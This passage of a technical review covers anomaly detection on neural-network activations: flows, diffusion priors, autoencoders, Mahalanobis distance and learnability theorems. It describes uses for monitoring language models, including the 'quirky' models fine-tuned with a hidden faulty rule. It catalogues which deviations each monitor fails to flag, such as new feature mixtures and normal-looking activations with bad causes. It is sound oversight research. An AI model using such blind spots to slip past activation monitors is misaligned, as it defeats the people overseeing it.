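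For a single activation from the Gaussian above, the score is ½ × |‖z‖² − 4,096|. A code at radius 32 scores 1,536 nats. The quantity ½‖z‖² has a standard deviation of about 45 nats on normal activations, so the test flags this code easily.

Larger batches make the test more sensitive because averaging over M independent inputs divides the normal variation by √M. The tokens of a prompt can serve as a batch if the engineer calibrates the test on whole prompts. However, averaging dilutes an anomaly that affects only a few tokens.

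Typicality can also miss anomalies because it reduces each activation to one number. The code (64, 0, …, 0) has exactly the typical length, so it scores 0, although its first entry is 64 standard deviations from the mean. A separate check on the largest code entry would catch it. Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh point out that an invertible map can turn any positive density on a convex region into a uniform one, which makes every point equally typical.

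### Foreign images with higher likelihoods

These problems attracted attention when flows gave some unfamiliar images a higher density than images like their training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They reported density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New photographs of the same kind averaged 3.464, while pictures of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 entries, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A flow trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing.

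The failure went in only one direction. A flow trained on house numbers gave the photographs a lower density, as it should.

Nalisnick and colleagues then looked at the two terms of the change-of-variables formula separately. House numbers had slightly less likely codes than photographs, but their much larger volume term outweighed this. The volume term can't be the whole explanation, though, because flows with a constant determinant failed in the same way. For those flows, the location and variance of the foreign data help explain the gap. For example, data with the same mean as a Gaussian but half its spread lie closer to the peak and have a higher average density under it.

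The typicality test did better in some of these cases. With Glow trained on the photographs, it flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and 100% of ten-image batches, while flagging about 1% of normal batches. With Glow trained on clothing images, it flagged 14% of two-image batches of handwritten digits and 100% of ten-image batches.

The batch test failed when the densities of normal and anomalous inputs overlapped. A different kind of density model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave letters and clothing almost the same range of densities, and the test flagged only 1% of letter batches even with 25 images in each. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) also object in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely normal or entirely anomalous.

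They trace the failure to how coupling layers reach a high likelihood. A large scale s increases the volume term, but it also magnifies the changed half of the image, which makes the code less likely. The layer can avoid this if its shift t nearly cancels that half, so it learns to predict some pixels from others. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any natural image, so a layer trained on photographs can predict house numbers too. Large patches of a single colour are especially easy to predict, which explains why simple images get such high densities.

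Kirichenko and colleagues also found that earlier layers can pass on information that helps later layers predict. They trained a flow on images of clothing, with each layer predicting one half of the image from the other. When they gave the flow a handwritten digit, its second layer correctly predicted half of it, because the first layer had encoded information about that half in the other one. When they put a bottleneck in the networks that compute s and t, the flow gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits.

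More generally, they prove that a good fit to normal data does little to constrain the density a model assigns to foreign data. For any bounded density, there is another that is identical at every training point but as high as desired at any finite set of other points. The training objective has the same value for both. What a flow treats as normal therefore depends heavily on its architecture, much as it does for an autoencoder.

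### High density in thin regions

A flow that gives images of house numbers a high density still never generates one. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains that this happens because a region can have a high density but contain hardly any probability if it is thin enough.

For example, suppose a model of three-entry vectors places 99% of its probability on a flat sheet and 1% on a line far away. The sheet has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.001 in the third, while the line has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other two. The line is then about ten times as dense at its centre as the sheet, because it has about a hundredth of the sheet's probability in a thousandth of the volume. A thinner line could have the same density with a negligible share of the samples.

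Kamkari and colleagues therefore flag an input if its density is low, or if its density is high but the model has few local dimensions around it. For a flow, they estimate the number of local dimensions by counting the directions in which a small change to the code noticeably changes the output. The table shows the AUROC for their flows.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Density | Density and local dimension |
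|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| Colour photographs | Celebrities' faces | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| House numbers | Colour photographs | 0.987 | 0.987 |

The combined figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, which an engineer couldn't identify without examples of anomalies. Counting dimensions for a language model would also require analysing a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for each activation, which is probably too slow for continuous monitoring.

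A density-ratio method in the same experiments raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.063 to 0.299, which is still worse than chance. When house numbers were the normal data instead, it scored 0.302, far below the 0.987 for density alone. Density ratios therefore lose most of their theoretical advantage if the background model is a poor match for the anomalies.

Kamkari and colleagues disagree with Le Lan and Dinh about whether a perfect model would fail on such images. They consider it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both the photographs and the house numbers, in which case the true density of photographs would be close to zero at every house number. Le Lan and Dinh argue that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data makes every image possible. An engineer should look for places where the model is wrong if Kamkari and colleagues are right, but otherwise needs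 to add assumptions about the anomalies.

### Flows fitted to network features

Flows detect anomalies much better from a network's activations than from pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues ran images through a classifier and trained flows on its 1,792-entry activations. With colour photographs as normal data, the AUROC rose from about 0.06 on pixels to 0.73 on activations when the anomalies were house numbers, and from 0.56 to nearly 1 when they were celebrities' faces. A likely reason is that activations describe what an image shows rather than how its neighbouring pixels are related. The smaller size alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the activations still had more than half as many entries as the images.

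*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) tested this on a larger scale by fitting a Glow flow to activations just before the final layer of ResNet50, the image classifier from the earlier tests. The table compares the flow's AUROC with that of ReAct, which caps the largest activations and then computes a score from the classifier's outputs.

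| Anomalies | Flow | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.982 | 0.904 |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 0.818 | 0.964 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 0.786 | 0.944 |
| Places | 0.725 | 0.919 |

The flow was best at detecting images that look nothing like the training data and clearly worse on ordinary photographs of unfamiliar subjects. Those photographs may be the better comparison for a monitor meant to detect unusual processing of ordinary prompts. The gap varied by network. On a transformer-based classifier, the flow beat ReAct on the first three collections and lost slightly on the fourth.

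Scaling activations to length 1 helped a lot on ResNet50, as it did for PCA. It raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.982 on textures and from 0.498 to 0.818 on iNaturalist. On the transformer, it made little difference on scenes and slightly worsened results on places.

Training the flow for longer made detection worse. With colour photographs as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, the AUROC was 0.961 at the start of training and 0.844 after about a thousand passes through the data. During training, the flow assigned higher density to the anomalies as well as to the normal data. Overfitting was only part of the problem, because the AUROC peaked long before the loss on held-out normal data began to rise. The best stopping point also depended on the anomalies, so an engineer with only a trusted set can't find it. Cook and colleagues therefore always trained for a single pass.

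More accurate density models did not reliably detect anomalies better. Residual flows model density more accurately than Glow, but they scored about the same on house numbers and worse on a harder set of photographs. The classifier mattered more than the density model. Across 80 classifiers, AUROC on textures was higher when activations from the same category formed tighter clusters (correlation 0.72).

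It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, whose activations don't have a fixed set of categories. Johnston and colleagues tested a flow on activations from their "quirky" language models, but most evidence on flows still comes from images.

### The Generative Latent Prior

The diffusion model that Luo and colleagues trained on a billion activations is called the Generative Latent Prior (GLP). It learns by flow matching, which mixes each activation x with Gaussian noise ε:

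xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0, xₜ is the original activation x, and at t = 1 it is pure noise ε. A neural network receives xₜ and t and outputs a vector v, which should equal ε − x, the direction from the activation to the noise. Training minimizes ‖v − (ε − x)‖² over random activations, noise and values of t.

Many normal activations could have produced the same xₜ, so the network's best prediction is an average over all of them. Subtracting tv from xₜ gives an estimate x̂ of the original activation. The error x − x̂ equals t times the error in v, so the squared reconstruction error is t² times the training loss. The GLP can also remove the noise gradually, moving from t to a slightly smaller t′ by adding (t′ − t)v and then predicting a new direction. Many small steps lead to one plausible activation rather than an average of several.

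Noise, rather than a bottleneck, limits how much information the GLP receives about the activation. If each entry of the activation has a variance of 1, the noisy version carries at most ½ log₂(1 + (1 − t)²/t²) bits about each entry. For 4,096 entries, that is about 13,000 bits at t = 0.1, 2,048 at t = 0.5 and 36 at t = 0.9. The GLP has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about normal activations.

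Luo and colleagues collected activations from the middle layer of each language model as it processed web text, and rescaled each entry to a variance of 1. They compared the GLP for Llama 8B, which has 3.4 billion parameters, with a sparse autoencoder in two ways.

| Measure | GLP | SAE | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance from real activations | 5.93 | 6.91 | 2.60 |
| Added language-model loss | 0.051 | 0.198 | 0 |

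Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. The GLP generated its activations from noise, while the SAE had the easier task of reconstructing real ones. The floor of 2.60 is the distance between two samples of real activations, so neither model matched the real distribution. A low distance is fairly weak evidence that a model will detect anomalies well, because a single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance, which is the model behind Mahalanobis distance, would score close to the floor.

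The second measure is more informative. The researchers replaced the activations in Llama 8B with reconstructions and recorded how much its loss on predicting text increased. For the GLP, they mixed in noise up to t = 0.5 and then removed it in 20 steps. The GLP's reconstructions raised the loss about a quarter as much as the SAE's, so they kept more of what the language model uses. On a version of Llama 8B trained to follow instructions, the added loss rose to 0.086 for the GLP and 0.222 for the SAE. An engineer who reuses a GLP trained on a related model should therefore recalibrate the threshold.

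Luo and colleagues mainly used the GLP to improve steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Strong steering tends to make the output less fluent. Adding noise to the steered activations and then removing it made the output more fluent at the same strength of effect.

This suggests that the GLP moves unnatural activations back towards normal ones, which is encouraging for anomaly detection. But steering still changed behaviour as intended, so the GLP must have kept much of the steering vector's content. It could also keep an anomaly that adds a familiar concept at a plausible strength, leaving little reconstruction error.

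### What each noise level can detect

The amount of noise determines which deviations a diffusion model corrects. This is easiest to see when normal activations are Gaussian. Dividing xₜ by 1 − t gives the original activation plus noise with a standard deviation of σ = t/(1 − t). Along a direction with normal variance λ, the best denoiser multiplies the noisy deviation from the mean by λ/(λ + σ²). A deviation of c therefore adds this much to the squared reconstruction error:

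c² × (σ²/(λ + σ²))²

If σ² is much smaller than λ, the denoiser keeps the deviation and the added error is close to zero. If σ² is much larger than λ, it removes the deviation and the added error is close to c².

The table applies this to the earlier example, where the normal variances are 9, 1 and 0.01. One anomaly deviates by 0.5 along the third direction, and the other deviates by 30 along the first.

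| Noise level | Average error on normal activations | Added by the deviation of 0.5 | Added by the deviation of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 (t = 0.09) | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| σ = 1 (t = 0.5) | 1.4 | 0.25 | 9 |
| σ = 10 (t = 0.91) | 9.3 | 0.25 | 758 |

The small deviation is detectable at low noise, but the large one is detectable only at higher noise levels, where the small one can no longer be distinguished from normal variation. A detector that used only t = 0.5, the level in the reconstruction tests above, would probably miss the small deviation.

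An engineer could score each activation at several noise levels and either compare each error with its normal range at that level or add the errors up. If the levels are evenly spaced in 1/σ² and cover its whole range, the errors along each direction sum to c²/λ. This is that direction's term in the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the sum treats both deviations correctly. For activations that aren't Gaussian, a similar sum gives the log density, which has the problems described above.

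Results on images suggest the choice between density and reconstruction matters. Kamkari and colleagues tested a diffusion model with colour photographs as normal data and house numbers as anomalies. The model's density gave an AUROC of 0.064, and a reconstruction method using the same model gave 0.876. Using local dimension along with density gave 0.944. However, the reconstruction method also used a separate pretrained network to judge how similar two images look, and there is no obvious equivalent for activations.

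### Scoring language-model activations

The simplest score from a GLP is its training loss on a new activation, averaged over several random draws of noise at each noise level. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss might flag unusual activations, but they didn't test this. The alternative is to remove the noise in many steps and measure how far the activation has moved. One evaluation of the 3.4-billion-parameter GLP takes roughly 40% as much computation per token as Llama 8B. Twenty steps would take about eight times as much as Llama 8B, so the training loss is more practical for routine monitoring.

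A trusted set is usually far too small to train a model of this size. An engineer would probably have to train on general text and use the trusted set only to calibrate the score. The GLP would then accept anything common in general text, even if it never occurs in trusted use. It also models one token at a time, so it can't detect an unusual sequence of individually normal activations.

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on three language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Its flow-matching model takes a written description as well as an activation. To classify a text, the model moves the activation partway towards noise and back, once with a description of toxic content and once with a description of harmless content. It then picks the description that gives the smaller reconstruction error. On a collection of toxic and harmless statements, the AUROC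 was between 0.88 and 0.92.

That is a good result, but the task was classification, not anomaly detection. The model learned from about 270,000 examples with descriptions, and someone has to supply the candidate descriptions in advance.

It is also unclear what the reconstruction error measures here. The method follows the learned flow in one direction and retraces the same path without adding random noise, so an exact calculation would return every activation unchanged, as an ordinary normalizing flow does. The error must come from approximating the path in steps, and it would shrink towards zero with smaller steps. Anyone adapting this method should keep the number of steps fixed, because changing it would change the score and invalidate the threshold.

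## Working out which anomalies each model lets through

Normal activations usually come in several kinds. A language model that writes both code and recipes may use some directions only for code and others only for recipes. An anomaly can then combine familiar directions that normally never occur together, and some reconstruction models will accept it. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) give a geometric account of when this happens.

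### Union, join and meet

Yamaç and colleagues treat each kind of normal data as a component, which may be curved but is roughly flat near any one point. The union is the set of points in at least one component. The join is the smallest flat space that contains every component, so it also includes sums of points from different components. The meet is the set of directions that all components share.

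For example, suppose activations have three entries. Activations for code vary along the first and third axes, and activations for recipes vary along the second and third. The union is then two planes, the join is the whole three-dimensional space, and the meet is the third axis, where the planes cross.

The union contains the meet, and the join contains the union. A larger set can only be closer to a given point s, so:

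dist(s, join) ≤ dist(s, union) ≤ dist(s, meet)

If a model always outputs the nearest point in its range, its reconstruction error is the squared distance from the input to that range. Such a model misses new mixtures when its range is close to the join, because their errors are low. When its range is close to the meet, normal activations get high errors and raise false alarms. Among ranges that contain all the normal data, the union itself gives anomalies the largest errors. Real autoencoders don't always output the nearest point, so their errors may not follow this pattern exactly.

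A linear model that reconstructs every point in the union with zero error also reconstructs every point in the join with zero error, including mixtures that never occur. Let P be the linear map, so P(u) = u for every u in the union. Any point v in the join is a sum of normal points, v = u₁ + … + u_M. Because P is linear, P(v) = P(u₁) + … + P(u_M) = u₁ + … + u_M = v. If all the anomalies lie in the join, every score is zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

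A model with too little capacity tends instead towards the meet, the directions that all components share. Suppose there are M equally common components, and each has some directions that no other component uses. If the variance along such a direction is b within its own component, it is only b/M across the whole trusted set. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so it drops this direction before a shared direction with variance a if a is greater than b/M. With 20 components, a direction used by only one of them would need more than 20 times the variance of a shared direction for PCA to keep it over the shared one.

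Yamaç and colleagues describe the result as false alarms. But an engineer who calibrates the threshold on normal data will hold the false-alarm rate fixed, so the threshold will rise and the detector will miss more anomalies.

They checked both failures on toy data with two flat components and anomalies in their join. A linear autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.456 with a two-number code and 0.422 with a one-number code. A ReLU autoencoder with a two-number code learned something close to the union and scored 1.000. A nonlinear model can therefore learn the union, but the reconstruction loss doesn't force it to.

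### A remedy tested on handwritten digits

The proposed remedy, called push and pull, adds a small perturbation to a normal example x to get x′, then trains the autoencoder on both. If x̂ is the reconstruction of x′ and d is a distance, the extra loss is:

d(x̂, x) + max(0, α × d(x′, x) − d(x̂, x′))

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean example. The second pushes it away from the perturbed example until the distance between the two is at least α times the size of the perturbation. When α = 0, only the first term has any effect, and the model is an ordinary denoising autoencoder.

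Yamaç and colleagues tested this on the task that Bouman and Heskes used, with the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal data and the other seven digits as anomalies. In some versions, they also froze the trained autoencoder and trained a second autoencoder on its codes.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder, two-number code | 0.866 |
| Autoencoder, nine-number code | 0.893 |
| Denoising only (α = 0) | 0.895 |
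| Push and pull | 0.897 |
| Push and pull, with a second autoencoder | 0.909 |
| The same, with a sparsity penalty | 0.928 |
| The same, with parts of the images masked in training | 0.929 |

Nearly half of the total gain came from enlarging the code. Push and pull added only 0.004 by itself, less than the variation between random seeds. A second autoencoder trained only to reconstruct the codes added nothing, so the improvement from these two methods depended on using them together. The sparsity penalty helped here but made detection worse when seven of the digits were normal.

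The average also doesn't show the large differences between anomalies. In a separate analysis, the researchers flagged an image if either the whole model's image error or the second autoencoder's error on the code exceeded its threshold. They set the two thresholds to flag 5% of normal images in total.

| Digit | Flagged by image error | Flagged by code error | Flagged by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
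| 8 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 12% | 58% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 87% |

Yamaç and colleagues explain that the first autoencoder can't represent an 8, so it produces a large image error. It can represent a 1, which seems to lie in the join of the normal digits but outside their union, so only the second autoencoder changes it much. Neither score detects most 9s, perhaps because a 9 looks so much like a 4 or a 7. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore miss one kind of anomaly almost entirely.

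Push and pull did much better at detecting damaged photographs. An ordinary autoencoder trained on clean photographs had an average AUROC of 0.440 for rain and 0.295 for underwater images. Push and pull raised these to 0.946 and 0.967, although it was trained with only blur, noise, resampling and compression as perturbations.

The theoretical guarantee applies only to the neighbourhoods that the perturbations reach. This could be a problem for language-model activations, because a random perturbation of a 4,096-entry vector has only about 1/4,096 of its squared length along any given direction. Perturbations that add a little of one normal component to another would test mixtures more directly.

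Push and pull also moved anomalies closer to the normal clusters in the code. With 4, 5 and 7 as normal digits, the typical distance from an anomaly to the nearest cluster centre fell by 12% to 16%, and many 1s came out looking like 7s. An engineer using this method should therefore measure how far the second autoencoder moves a code, since the output may look normal even when the input did not.

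### One example through every model

A small example shows how the models differ. Suppose activations have three entries, and each normal activation lies on the first or second axis, between 1 and 3 units from the origin. Half lie on each axis, spread evenly, and every entry has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Four new activations arrive:

- A = (2, 0, 1) has a component in an unfamiliar direction.
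- B = (20, 0, 0) has a familiar direction but is far too long.
- C = (2, 2, 0) is a new mixture of two familiar directions.
- D = (2, 0, 0) is a perfectly normal activation that the network reached for a bad reason.

The PCA detector keeps two directions and measures from the origin instead of the mean. The SAE has learned one feature for each of the two axes. A zero-mean Gaussian represents a linear VAE, whose full score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. The ideal density is the exact distribution of normal activations, which a perfect flow or diffusion model would learn.

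| Score | Threshold that flags 5% of normal cases | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA reconstruction error | 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAE error, at most one active feature | 0.06 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| SAE error, at most two active features | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, mean of zero | 6.2 | 102 | 185 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Ideal density, in nats below D | 3 | 50 | over 14,000 | 200 | 0 |

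PCA catches only A, because the two axes span a plane that contains the other three points. An SAE limited to one feature also catches C, since it has to drop one of the two directions. If it can use two features, it reconstructs C perfectly and catches only A.

The Gaussian catches A and B but misses C. The average squared length of a normal activation is 13/3, ignoring noise, so the variance along each of the first two axes is 13/6. C therefore scores (4 + 4) ÷ (13/6) ≈ 3.7, which is lower than the score of some normal activations. For example, (3, 0, 0), at the end of an axis, scores 9 ÷ (13/6) ≈ 4.2.

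Centring the Gaussian on the true mean, (1, 1, 0), changes which mixtures it misses. C now scores about 12, well above the threshold, but the mean itself scores 0, as in the earlier example with two clusters. Linear VAEs normally learn a mean, so they would be more likely to miss (1, 1, 0) than (2, 2, 0).

Yamaç and colleagues model each flat component as extending forever, so the union doesn't explain why B is abnormal. Catching B requires a score that also accounts for where normal activations lie along the axis.

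No score computed from the activation can detect D, because D is identical to a normal activation. The engineer would have to monitor another layer or token where the cause is still visible, or examine the network's mechanisms directly.

### Which deviations each score detects

The table below adds a few more scores and a fifth activation, (0, 0, 0), in which the usual content is missing. In the table, an SAE feature counts as active only if it is clearly above the noise.

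| Score | New direction (A) | Unusual length (B) | New mixture (C) | Missing content | Normal state, bad cause (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of PCA or a linear VAE | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| SAE error, one feature | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| SAE error, two features | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Number of active SAE features | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mahalanobis distance from zero, or full linear VAE score | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
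| The same, flagged if unusually high or low | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ideal density | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An activation with missing content is often easier to reconstruct than a normal one. In the experiment on damaged photographs, a VAE had an average AUROC of only 0.133 for blurred images because it reconstructed them better than sharp ones.

Scores that compare SAE codes, like the one Karmacharya and colleagues use, catch C if the SAE can use two features, but the reconstruction error then misses it. If the SAE can use only one, the code for C looks like that of a normal activation, and only the reconstruction error catches C.

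In this example, an engineer could match the ideal density by combining the one-feature SAE's error with upper and lower limits on the activation's length. This works because each normal activation needs exactly one feature. Real activations need dozens, so an SAE that reconstructs them can also reconstruct many more new mixtures of features.

### Unseen combinations in large dictionaries

The SAE in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) has 82,944 features, of which 64 are active at a time. There are about 5 × 10²²⁵ ways to choose those 64. A training set of a billion tokens can contain at most a billion of these combinations, so almost all of them are absent from training. The SAE will still reconstruct an unseen combination well if its encoder picks out the right features, but it may not always do so, because many features point in similar directions.

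Language models process arbitrary combinations of SAE features differently from real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features. They then moved real activations in an early layer towards these and other targets in 100 small steps, and recorded when the final layer's activations changed fastest. On average, this happened at step 41 when the target was another real activation, at step 50 when they had made the target by replacing each active feature with a random one about equally common, and at step 52 when the target was a random point from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

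Choosing features whose angles to one another resembled those in a real activation lowered the average to step 43. These artificial activations were still less stable than real ones, in which small changes have little effect on the final layer. An SAE's range and a Mahalanobis detector's acceptance region therefore both contain many points that the network processes differently from real activations.

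A detector can't simply flag every combination of features missing from the trusted set, because even most pairs rarely or never occur there. The pairwise model that Bhalla and colleagues fitted may help. On synthetic data with 512 features, the groups it found matched the true ones. But a larger dictionary may have less of this structure. In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke reports that groups of co-occurring features in GPT-2 became smaller and rarer as the SAE grew.

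Another option is to compare each activation only with similar normal ones. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) argues that different features are active in different neighbourhoods of concepts, which makes detection feasible even with 16,384 features. On models with at least 8 billion parameters, switching CVDD, an existing detector trained only on safe data, from dense activations to SAE features raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. This suggests that SAE features can be useful for anomaly detection even if the SAE's reconstruction error misses too many anomalies.

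### What normal data alone can't teach

A better model can't close all of these gaps, because a trusted set contains no information about anomalies. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues study this limit mathematically. They call detection learnable if some method approaches the best possible error rate as the number of normal examples grows. The method must do so at a guaranteed rate for every pair of normal and anomalous distributions under consideration.

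They prove that detection isn't learnable if every pair is possible. The problem is overlap, where normal and anomalous inputs produce the same activation, as with D. Suppose 10% of normal activations and 50% of anomalous ones fall in the same region, and the detector is right everywhere else. Accepting the region causes fewer errors if fewer than one input in six is anomalous, and flagging it causes fewer errors if more are. The detector can't learn from the trusted set how common anomalies are or how many fall in that region, so it can't learn whether to accept or flag the region. When normal data form a single class and the detector is a standard neural network, one overlapping pair among the possibilities is enough to make detection unlearnable.

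Fang, Li and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection with the same kind of detector is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Activations on a computer technically meet this condition, but a vector with 4,096 16-bit entries has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values, far too many for the guarantee to be useful. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) extends the theory to commonly used evaluation metrics and again proves several impossibility theorems.

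*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that allowing any kind of detector doesn't help either. A finite sample is always consistent with many normal distributions, and a point that is normal under one may be anomalous under another. If 10% of inputs are anomalous, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below 9% in every case where the normal and anomalous distributions don't overlap. A detector that never flags anything has an error rate of 10%.

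Detection becomes learnable with stronger assumptions. If every anomaly is more than some known distance τ from all normal points, the detector can accept everything within τ of a trusted example and flag the rest. It will never accept an anomaly, and its false alarms will become rarer as the trusted set grows. In the worked example, A is 1 unit from the nearest axis, C is 2 units away, and B is 17 units beyond the end of the normal range. A detector that accepts only points within half a unit of a trusted example would therefore flag all three.

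This method may need an enormous trusted set. Covering a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 4τ would take more than a trillion examples. To bound the number of examples in advance, Garov and Chaudhuri also have to assume that the normal data occupy a region of limited size. They prove similar results when the density of the normal data or of the anomalies is known to be smooth.

These theorems are about worst cases, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may be easier. Still, the theorems imply that every detector relies on some assumption about anomalies, even if the engineer didn't choose it deliberately. Fang, Li and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

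### Synthetic probes

An engineer can measure many of these gaps before using a detector, without any real anomalies, by altering held-out trusted activations in known ways and recording how many the detector flags at its working threshold.

| Probe | How to build it | What a low detection rate indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Stretching | Multiply an activation's deviation from the mean by 2, 5 and 10 | The detector ignores length |
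| Shrinking | Multiply the deviation by 0.5, 0.1 and 0 | It accepts missing content |
| New direction | Add steps of increasing size along directions with little normal variance, and along random ones | Normal variation or a poor fit hides new directions |
| Mixing | Average two trusted activations of different kinds, or add their deviations from the mean | The range is close to the join |
| Gaussian copy | Draw random points with the same mean and covariance as the trusted set | It uses little beyond means and covariances |
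| Feature swap | Replace each active SAE feature with an equally common one at the same strength, then decode | It accepts unseen combinations |
| Decoder search | Search the code for outputs with very low reconstruction error | The model reconstructs some abnormal points well |
| Held-out kind | Refit the detector without one topic or task, then test it on that topic or task | It may miss other unfamiliar content |

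The feature swap follows the method of Giglemiani and colleagues. Their version that also matches the angles between features would be a stricter test. The decoder search is the check Bouman and Heskes recommend.

The size of a deviation matters as much as its type. For each probe, the engineer can find the smallest deviation that the detector catches 90% of the time. They can then insert a deviation of that size into the network and measure how much the output changes. A missed deviation probably matters if it changes the network's answers, but may not if it has almost no effect on the network.

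Feature swaps need an extra control. An activation decoded from an SAE lacks the part of a real activation that the SAE can't reconstruct, so its reconstruction error may be unusually low. Adding the original activation's error vector back after the swap makes the comparison fairer. Anyone who trains a detector with push and pull should also test it on perturbations that differ from those used in training.

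The held-out test also shows how often the detector would flag harmless new topics, so it helps to decide in advance which topics the detector should accept.

D is already a normal activation, so an engineer can't imitate it by altering an activation. To test for that kind of anomaly, the engineer needs a network whose mechanisms they know, such as one with a planted backdoor.

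## Comparing the models on the same language-model activations

Johnston and colleagues built networks whose mechanisms they partly knew and ran several detectors on them, including Mahalanobis distance, a sparse autoencoder and a normalizing flow. Their study is the most direct comparison of these detectors on a language model, although they left out reconstruction error.

### The quirky language models

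The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on simple questions with two possible answers. Five tasks covered addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring and modular addition. The others covered city populations, hemispheres, text sentiment, science questions and whether one sentence follows from another. As described earlier, the models answer correctly for Alice-like names and follow a faulty rule for Bob-like ones. According to Keenan and colleagues, Bob raises the first digit of every sum by one in the addition task, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

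The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, and the test set contained the hardest quarter, with new names. A good detector therefore had to tolerate the changes in difficulty and names while still flagging the faulty rule.

The faulty rules sometimes give the right answer. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.750 on questions where the faulty and correct rules agree and 0.712 where they disagree, so it was not just detecting wrong answers.

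Llama never learned Bob's rule on three tasks (hemispheres, science questions and sentence pairs), so these tasks happen to test whether Mahalanobis distance was detecting names. It scored 0.517, 0.365 and 0.532 on them, so the names alone were not enough for it to identify the Bob prompts there.

### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

One SAE score was the number of active features that were never active on the trusted set. The other was the Mahalanobis distance of the code, with the features treated as independent. The flow mapped activations to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The flow's two scores were its density and the Mahalanobis distance of its outputs. The table also includes the local outlier factor, which compares how closely the trusted examples are packed around an activation with how closely they are packed around its nearest neighbours.

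| Detector | Arithmetic (5 tasks) | Population and sentiment | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, raw activations | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor, raw activations | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance, flow outputs | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.737 |
| Flow density | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis distance, SAE codes | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.729 |
| Newly active SAE features | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.737 |

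No task had a score close to the 0.741 average. Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on population and sentiment, where Llama had learned Bob's rule. The average also includes the three tasks with nothing to detect. Without them, Mahalanobis distance scores 0.857 on raw activations and 0.856 on flow outputs, and the local outlier factor falls behind at 0.843.

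The choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. Replacing raw activations with flow outputs or SAE codes changed the average for Mahalanobis distance by at most 0.012. Replacing the flow's density with Mahalanobis distance on the same outputs raised the average by 0.156.

Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance on raw activations and the count of new SAE features had a correlation of 0.99. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most activation-based detectors end up drawing the same distinctions. They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence because it compares AUROCs rather than the scores of individual prompts. Any two detectors with AUROCs near 1 on arithmetic and near 0.5 elsewhere will have a correlation close to 1, even if they miss different prompts.

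Detectors that used a different kind of information behaved differently. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer would change if part of its activations were replaced, for example by their average. The AUROCs of one detector based on this method had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of Mahalanobis distance. The detector was no better on average for Llama, but on Mistral's sentence-pair task it scored 0.957, while the local outlier factor on raw activations scored 0.513.

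### Why the flow's density did so badly

On the addition task, the flow's density had an average AUROC of 0.475 over the layers tested, while Mahalanobis distance on the flow's outputs averaged 0.994. The flow was trained on activations from the original Llama model, before fine-tuning. EleutherAI, which published an account of the same experiments, suggests that either the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts shifted the flow's outputs, so that even normal activations no longer matched the distribution the flow was trained to produce.

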